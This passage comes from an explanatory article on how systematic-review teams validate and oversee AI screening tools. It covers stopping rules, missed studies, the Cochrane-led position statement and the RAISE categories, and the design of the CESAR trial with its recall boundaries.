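Fletcher and Stevenson tested the approach on 68 outcomes from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, using these and other payoffs. "Batch" is the version of their rule that evaluates several records at a time. The comparison rules include Knee, from their earlier study, and GRLStop, a machine-learning rule trained to reach recall targets.

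| Rule | Average records read | Relevant studies found | Wrong verdicts out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed 100 records | 100 | 37% | 17 |
| Batch | 621 | 39% | 8 |
| Knee | 1,586 | 85% | 1 |
| GRLStop | 6,012 | 100% | 0 |

Batch had the best overall score, which is the value of the decisions minus a penalty for each record read. But that ranking depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. A wrong verdict scores 0.5 lower than a right one. At 0.0001 per record, the lowest reading penalty the researchers tried, that equals the penalty for reading 5,000 records. Reading that many would take 42 to 83 hours at 30 seconds to a minute each, which seems far too little for a decision about how to diagnose a disease in thousands of patients.

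The table allows a reader to substitute another price. Moving from Batch to Knee costs about 9,400 extra records for each wrong verdict avoided, or 80 to 160 hours. Most health systems would surely pay that. Moving from Knee to GRLStop costs about 300,000 records, or at least 2,500 hours, to avoid the one remaining mistake, and there the case for stopping is much stronger. (When the researchers set the payoffs so that weak evidence was enough to adopt a test, simply reading 100 records scored better than any of their own rules.)

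The idea suits patent searches better than most systematic reviews. Fletcher and Stevenson also tested it on patents, where a single earlier invention is enough to defeat an application. In that test, the simplest version of the rule required reading about six documents on average and led to the right decision 92% of the time, while finding less than a tenth of the relevant documents. A systematic review can rarely rely on so few documents, because its answer builds up over many studies and different readers use it for different decisions. A study that hardly affects the average benefit may be the only one to report a rare side effect.

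### The studies nobody found

A more basic objection is that the probability *b* is calculated only from the studies already found. If the unread studies differ from these, the software may report 99% confidence in the wrong answer. A ranking model makes such a difference more likely because it puts records similar to those already found first.

Most outcome-based evaluations can't test for this. Fletcher and Stevenson counted a verdict as right if it matched the result of all the studies in the original Cochrane review, so any study missing from that review was absent from both sides of the comparison. Gates and colleagues removed studies from finished reviews but could not add any that the reviews had missed.

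The study by Hamilton and colleagues has the same limitation, although its results look reassuring. Two experienced reviewers independently repeated the full-text screening, data extraction and main meta-analysis of ten reviews published in November 2020. They worked from the papers that the original authors had included or had rejected at full text, so they could not find studies missed at the abstract stage. At first, eight of the ten results differed from the original by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its interval. After the team resolved discrepancies in screening and data, five still did, but none differed in direction or statistical significance. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies seldom affected the results in a meaningful way.

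To learn whether missed studies matter, a team has to find some. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, first screened its 1,743 records with an explicit set of rules. During peer review, the team applied a second, independently specified procedure and settled the 250 disagreements between the two. This recovered three eligible studies, two of which are now among the more consequential in the review.

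Recovered studies also offer some evidence about the ones still missing. If their results resemble those of the studies already in the review, the remaining gaps are less likely to change the conclusion. If the recovered studies are larger, better conducted or less favourable to the treatment, the team has good reason to keep reading, even if the pooled estimate looks stable. Three studies are weak evidence, though, and *Large language models for systematic reviews* (2026), a survey of published evaluations, found that researchers usually report good performance but rarely report safeguards that a reader could verify. If a review publishes its list of excluded records with the tool's decision on each, others can at least look for the studies it missed.

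## What Cochrane and its partners require, and the study testing AI tools

Organisations that publish systematic reviews set conditions for using AI, so a review team isn't entirely free to decide how much of a tool's work to check. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (which began in nursing) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint position on AI use.

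*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the four organisations expect of their authors. Authors stay responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use an AI tool. They may use AI only if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They must keep human oversight and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. The statement's definition of AI includes rule-based software and trained classifiers, so a team that lets an older classifier exclude records has the same duties as one that uses a language model.

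The review team must justify using a tool, but the statement is flexible about how. The team can point to the tool's justified use in another review of similar scope, and it "may need to" pilot the tool, depending on how certain the team is. This flexibility is risky for language models, because a model's recall can differ greatly even between two psychiatric reviews, as Godhwani and Benrimoh found.

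### What human oversight means

The joint statement does not specify how many records people should read. Flemyng and colleagues describe weighing a tool's benefits and risks as the foundation of human oversight. In *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, Flemyng (2026) states more explicitly that a team meets the requirement for human oversight by taking responsibility for the review, justifying the tool and reporting its use. The requirement does not include having a person check each exclusion, though readers who see "human oversight" in a Cochrane review may assume it does.

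Cochrane's rapid reviews group is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) tell review teams not to let AI fully automate any step, and want a person to verify all of its outputs. Taken literally, that forbids a tool from excluding records on its own, however well it did on a pilot. They encourage teams to use AI as a second check, for instance to re-examine abstracts that a single reviewer has excluded. A person has already read every record by then, so the tool can only bring back records that the reviewer excluded.

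Oddly, rapid reviews have the tighter rule, even though they accept some loss of rigour. The two statements came out within weeks of each other, and Gartlehner and Candyce Hamel co-wrote both. By contrast, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, a lecture at the German health technology institute IQWiG, Flemyng and Lenkewitz gave the example of a continually updated review on climate change and health that a government needs quickly for national policy. If the AI tool performs acceptably, it could make the title and abstract decisions itself, provided that the software flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. If it doesn't perform acceptably, it could still make suggestions.

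### The five RAISE categories

The detailed guidance is in RAISE, a collection of three papers that the four organisations support. It is longer than the joint statement and separate from it, though The New Republic treats the two as one document. According to Thomas and Hair, RAISE began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, and a first version followed in September 2024. More than 30 people from review organisations around the world have since joined the original team. The first paper has recommendations for everyone involved, from reviewers to software companies. The second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them.

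The March 2026 version of the third paper sorts uses of AI into five categories, and Cochrane has reproduced them. The table adds the disclosure Flemyng lists for each category. The examples in the last two rows come from Nested Knowledge's summary of RAISE.

| Category | What a team may do with the output | Example | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use it directly, allowing for known limitations | Grouping papers by topic to explore a field | Brief justification |
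| Human verification required | Use it after people have checked it, typically all of it | Drafting a protocol | How people checked it, and why the team used AI |
| Requires validation within the review | Use it if the tool performs adequately in a test on this review | Screening records | How the team tested it, and why the team used AI |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Rework it extensively, or use it alongside established methods without replacing them | AI searches that supplement a conventional search | The same as for validation |
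| Not acceptable for use | Nothing | Combining results across studies with a language model | Not applicable |

The category depends on the task as well as the type of tool. For example, AI agents that run their own searches are acceptable for exploring the literature early on, but not for a review's formal search.

Teams that can't test a tool properly can also fall back on the exploratory category. *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues* (2026) applies it to quick overviews of research in which AI has classified the studies. If checks have exposed weaknesses, or there was no time for enough checking, the paper restricts the map to early discussions about where an in-depth review should focus. Missing a tenth of the studies may lead a review to the wrong answer but still leave a map good enough to point policymakers to the right topic.

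### Why screening requires validation

The workload of verifying every record is one reason screening falls under validation. Another is probably that an eligibility decision can be right or wrong against a reference standard, so a team can score a tool on some of its records and learn something about the rest. A proposed research question has no such standard, so someone has to read it and judge whether it is good.

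Teams can still choose to verify the screening. For any tool based on a language model, Flemyng lets them either verify or show that the tool is adequate. Nested Knowledge gives its customers the same choice, and tells those who verify to check all of the screening. Oliveira and colleagues chose verification and had a person read all 1,960 exclusions. A team that re-reads only the records its tool kept has neither verified the screening nor shown that the tool is adequate.

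Teams have to test a tool within the review itself. Nested Knowledge keeps a catalogue of validation studies, including one that reports recall above 90% for its whole automated workflow. Such studies can help a team choose a tool, but the company accepts that its screening feature still needs checking in each review. Teams using language models can largely no longer rely on validation from somebody else's similar review. Flemyng currently advises them to "proceed with mitigations" for all language models, which means verifying the output or validating the model in the review at hand.

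Before any of that, RAISE asks teams to assess five things on paper: the tool's purpose, its training and testing data, its measured performance, its usability, and its transparency and licensing. Flemyng's reasons for stopping at this point include performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies, terms that let the company train on uploaded papers with no way to opt out, and no way to audit decisions. Under the first of these, Elicit's own measurement of 97% recall for abstract screening would not be enough to justify using the tool.

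The main gap is that "adequate" is vague. The definition Cochrane reproduces gives "comparable to human performance" as an example but doesn't specify which humans. A team could compare its tool with a single screener or with a pair, and pairs had about 11 points higher recall in the Cochrane Crowd trial.

### What authors must disclose

The joint statement requires authors to name the tool, its version and the dates of use, and to describe which parts of the review it affected. They must justify their choice of tool with evidence, explain how they validated it for this review, declare any financial or other interest in it, and comment on the likely impact of its limitations. Where practical, they should also publish prompts, outputs and code. They generally don't need to report using AI to correct spelling or grammar.

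The plan belongs in the protocol, which a team writes before screening begins. A team that sees its tool's recall before deciding what recall is acceptable will usually choose a threshold the tool meets. Flemyng also wants teams to set thresholds in advance.

Cochrane's template for the disclosure has improved since 2025. The first version had teams explain how they had established that the tool was sound. The 2026 version that Flemyng quotes also has them state the degree of human oversight, including any steps to review, verify or override the tool's output. Readers can then tell whether someone read every exclusion.

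Neither version of the template requires the counts that a reader needs to judge the test. A team could complete the template by writing that it validated the tool on 300 random records and found its performance adequate. If 1% of records were relevant, that sample would contain only about three relevant records, far too few to establish the tool's recall. Reporting three numbers would remove most of the uncertainty: how many relevant records the test contained, how many of them the tool found, and how many of its exclusions people re-read.

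### Why there is no minimum recall

The joint statement and RAISE also set no minimum recall or minimum sample size, partly because there is no consensus about what counts as good enough. Tolerance for error also differs between reviews. Flemyng and colleagues ask teams to consider who will use the review, what it is for, how much risk of error is acceptable in its findings, and what could reduce that risk.

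A single numerical threshold would also work badly for statistical reasons. If teams had to prove 95% recall, a team whose review had only ten relevant studies would have to read nearly everything. A rule loose enough for small reviews would let teams working on large ones miss studies they could have found with little extra work. Leaving out a number is therefore defensible, but each team then sets its own standard, and readers can't assume that two "validated" reviews passed similar tests.

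Cochrane ran an open survey from 3 June to 2 July 2025 on what people expect of evidence synthesis that uses AI. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports that 92 people answered. The expected recall for screening with AI ranged from 85% to 92.5%. These figures are probably medians for questions that varied the type of review and the confidence in the result. Respondents wanted higher accuracy in systematic reviews than in other types of review, at least for searching and screening.

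Those expectations are about equal to or slightly above what one careful person achieves, and well below what two achieve. There is also little sign that respondents held AI to a higher standard than people. For searching, they expected recall of 85% to 95% from people alone and 90% to 95% with AI.

However, the survey is weak evidence for a standard. Anyone interested in the subject could answer, and some respondents were unsure what precision and recall meant in context or how to interpret the survey's distinction between high and low confidence. Respondents also supported AI as long as its errors didn't affect a review's findings, but no recall figure can guarantee that, because recall doesn't show which studies are missing.

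### How Cochrane chose two tools to test

Cochrane is now collecting better evidence in a study called CESAR, short for Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods. Cochrane invited developers to submit tools and received 48 proposals. According to Cochrane, 18 passed an initial check that they covered screening or data extraction, were already available and would be affordable. Staff scored these, giving double weight to alignment with RAISE and to the quality of past evaluations. Seven volunteers from the AI methods group that Cochrane runs with its partners then considered the top nine, dropped two that lacked public evaluation studies and ranked the rest.

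Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for the study, with the other five in reserve in case either fails. Cochrane stresses that selecting a tool is not an endorsement, and that it judged the proposals on what developers submitted, without using the tools.

Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* gives RAISE alignment scores for the nine shortlisted tools, but the outcome did not simply follow those scores. Nested Knowledge had the highest, 8 out of 10, but Laser AI had 6, behind otto-SR, Elicit, ASReview and Loon Lens, which scored 7. Cochrane preferred tools that handle both screening and data extraction, so that authors would not have to learn several. This counted against the only open-source tool in the final seven, which doesn't extract data. Cochrane also excluded systems that carry out several tasks in a row with no human oversight, and marked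 down tools that leave users to write their own prompts.

### What CESAR measures

Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, modelled the CESAR study on the adaptive platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments at once. Those trials compared every treatment with one shared control group, dropped treatments that didn't work, and added new ones without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is the conventional method, in which two trained researchers independently complete each step.

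The study covers 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews. The team allocates the tools to reviews by block randomisation to keep the numbers balanced. It compares human-only, semi-automated and fully automated versions of abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Running the automated versions alongside the conventional method lets Cochrane test arrangements that it would not yet accept in a published review.

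Using updates also reduces the risk that a language model saw the answers during training, because an update looks for newer studies and nobody has yet published the decisions about those. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare a model that has seen the answers to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper.

CESAR measures accuracy, usability, and the time from starting a task to having a verified output. It also runs each fully automated task ten times within a day to see whether recall changes from run to run. These repeated runs detect randomness in the tool, but not later changes to the underlying model.

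The study also grades errors by their potential effect. A major error could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected. A moderate error may change how people interpret the data but doesn't lead to a wrong conclusion. An inconsequential difference most likely changes nothing. The team will then trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings.

This last measurement may be the most useful part of the study. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, calls CESAR the first study that aims to quantify how AI errors affect a review's findings. That overlooks the 2020 study by Gates and colleagues, but CESAR will also cover current tools and data extraction errors.

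### What the dropping rules can show

At the interim analysis, the CESAR team drops a tool that crosses either of two boundaries, one for its measured performance and one for the optimistic end of its 95% confidence interval. Flemyng published the figures for both boundaries in June 2026.

| Measure | Drop if the measured value is | Drop if the upper confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, screening | Below 80% | Below 95% |
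| Specificity, full-text screening only | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Recall, data extraction | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Share of major errors, data extraction | Above 3% | Above 2% |

A tool must also score at least 57 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and the study aims for 75. Gartlehner's slides list the same boundaries for screening but slightly different ones for data extraction, including 90% and 98% for recall.

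The screening boundaries come largely from the survey. According to Gartlehner, the lower and upper boundaries are the 25th and 75th percentiles of respondents' expectations. About three-quarters of respondents therefore expected recall above the lower boundary of 80%, so a tool with exactly 80% recall would stay in the study despite falling short of what most of them expected. Because the boundaries are based on opinion, they don't measure how much a missed study matters.

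Suppose a tool finds 8 of the 10 relevant records in a review. Its measured recall is 80%, which is not below the first boundary. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so its upper end is above the second boundary. The tool stays, although the data are also compatible with it missing more than half of the relevant studies.

The table repeats the calculation for larger tests.

| Relevant records in the test | Fewest the tool can find and stay | Lower end of its confidence interval |
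|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (80%) | 44% |
| 20 | 17 (85%) | 62% |
| 50 | 44 (88%) | 76% |
| 100 | 90 (90%) | 82% |

A tool with a true recall of 70% would pass a test with ten relevant records 38% of the time. It would pass 11% of the time with 20 records and almost never with 100. A tool with a true recall of 95% would fail the ten-record test only about once in 90 attempts.

Drug trials use a stricter test. Researchers call a new drug "non-inferior" to an old one only if it is not unacceptably worse even at the pessimistic end of the interval. CESAR calls its second boundary a non-inferiority margin but applies it to the optimistic end, so a tool that stays in the study has only avoided being clearly bad. That is a sensible way to decide which tools are worth more of the author teams' time, but it doesn't certify the tools that stay. Even a tool that found all ten relevant records would have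 an interval starting at 69%.

Fewer major errors are better, so the optimistic end of the interval is the lower one. If the study applies the 2% boundary to the upper limit, a tool would have to extract more than 180 items without a major error to stay. The team presumably means the lower limit, but the difference is large enough that it should specify which one.

Each tool may well be tested on only a small number of relevant records. The 12 Cochrane reviews in the otto-SR rerun originally included about five studies each. If the reviews in this study are similar and each tool gets half of the 10 to 15, it would be tested on roughly 25 to 40 included studies. Updates may add fewer studies than the original reviews included. The count would be higher if the team scores abstract screening against every record that reached full text. The updates are also a convenience sample, and Gartlehner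 describes the planned analysis as exploratory and descriptive.

CESAR has no specificity boundary for abstract screening, which fits the priority reviewers give to recall. But a tool that kept every abstract would have perfect recall and pass, so its failure to exclude anything would have to show up in the time measurements.

### Conflicts of interest and missing results

Gartlehner, the study's principal investigator, also works with RTI International, an American research institute that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. Gartlehner discloses this on the slides and declares no personal relationship with Nested Knowledge or Laser AI. The fixed boundaries, public protocol and randomised allocation limit how far an interest could affect the results. Grading errors leaves more room for judgement, so it would help if the graders didn't know which tool or person had made each error.

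The people who wrote the rules, the guidance and the test are also largely the same. Of the 13 people who wrote the joint statement, nine co-wrote RAISE, as Flemyng and colleagues declare, and nine co-wrote the CESAR protocol. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and does not imply bias towards a product, but it means that agreement between the three documents is not independent support for any of them.

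Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later that year. A journal published the protocol in August, and Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) wrote about the study in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, on a blog for World Evidence-Based Healthcare Day in October. A full report of the results does not appear to have come out by early December. Cochrane's advice has not visibly changed in the meantime, and in October it was still introducing reviewers to the RAISE framework in its webinar *A framework for selecting and using AI tools*.

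### Other official bodies

Agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for rely heavily on systematic reviews, and some have taken their own positions on AI. In 2024 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) urged caution about AI and called for transparency, rigour and human supervision, according to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a paper on reviews in health economics. Canada's Drug Agency, which drew on the NICE position, acknowledges AI's potential benefits but wants teams to use it only when it is appropriate and adds value.

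As summarised there, both positions are statements of principle, similar in spirit to the joint statement. They are also partly connected to Cochrane's thinking, since Chris Kamel of Canada's Drug Agency co-wrote the rapid reviews statement. The practical difference is that a Cochrane author justifies a tool to editors, whereas a drug company that submits a review to NICE justifies it to a committee deciding whether to fund the company's product. A missed unfavourable trial is more suspicious in the company's review, even if a tool dropped it by accident.

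In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are revising their 2011 standards for systematic reviews, with funding from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. The remit of the project, *Finding What Works in Health Care*, includes the "appropriate use and human oversight of AI". The committee must also consider how to balance speed against rigour and whether the standards suit rapid and scoping reviews.

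The revision was still in progress in spring 2026. On 23 April, the committee heard about the updated RAISE guidance at the National Academies' session *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). In their slides, Thomas and Hair propose that the new standards adopt the same four expectations as the joint statement: responsibility, demonstrated rigour, full reporting and human oversight. If the committee agrees and adds nothing more specific, American review teams will also have to choose their own minimum recall.
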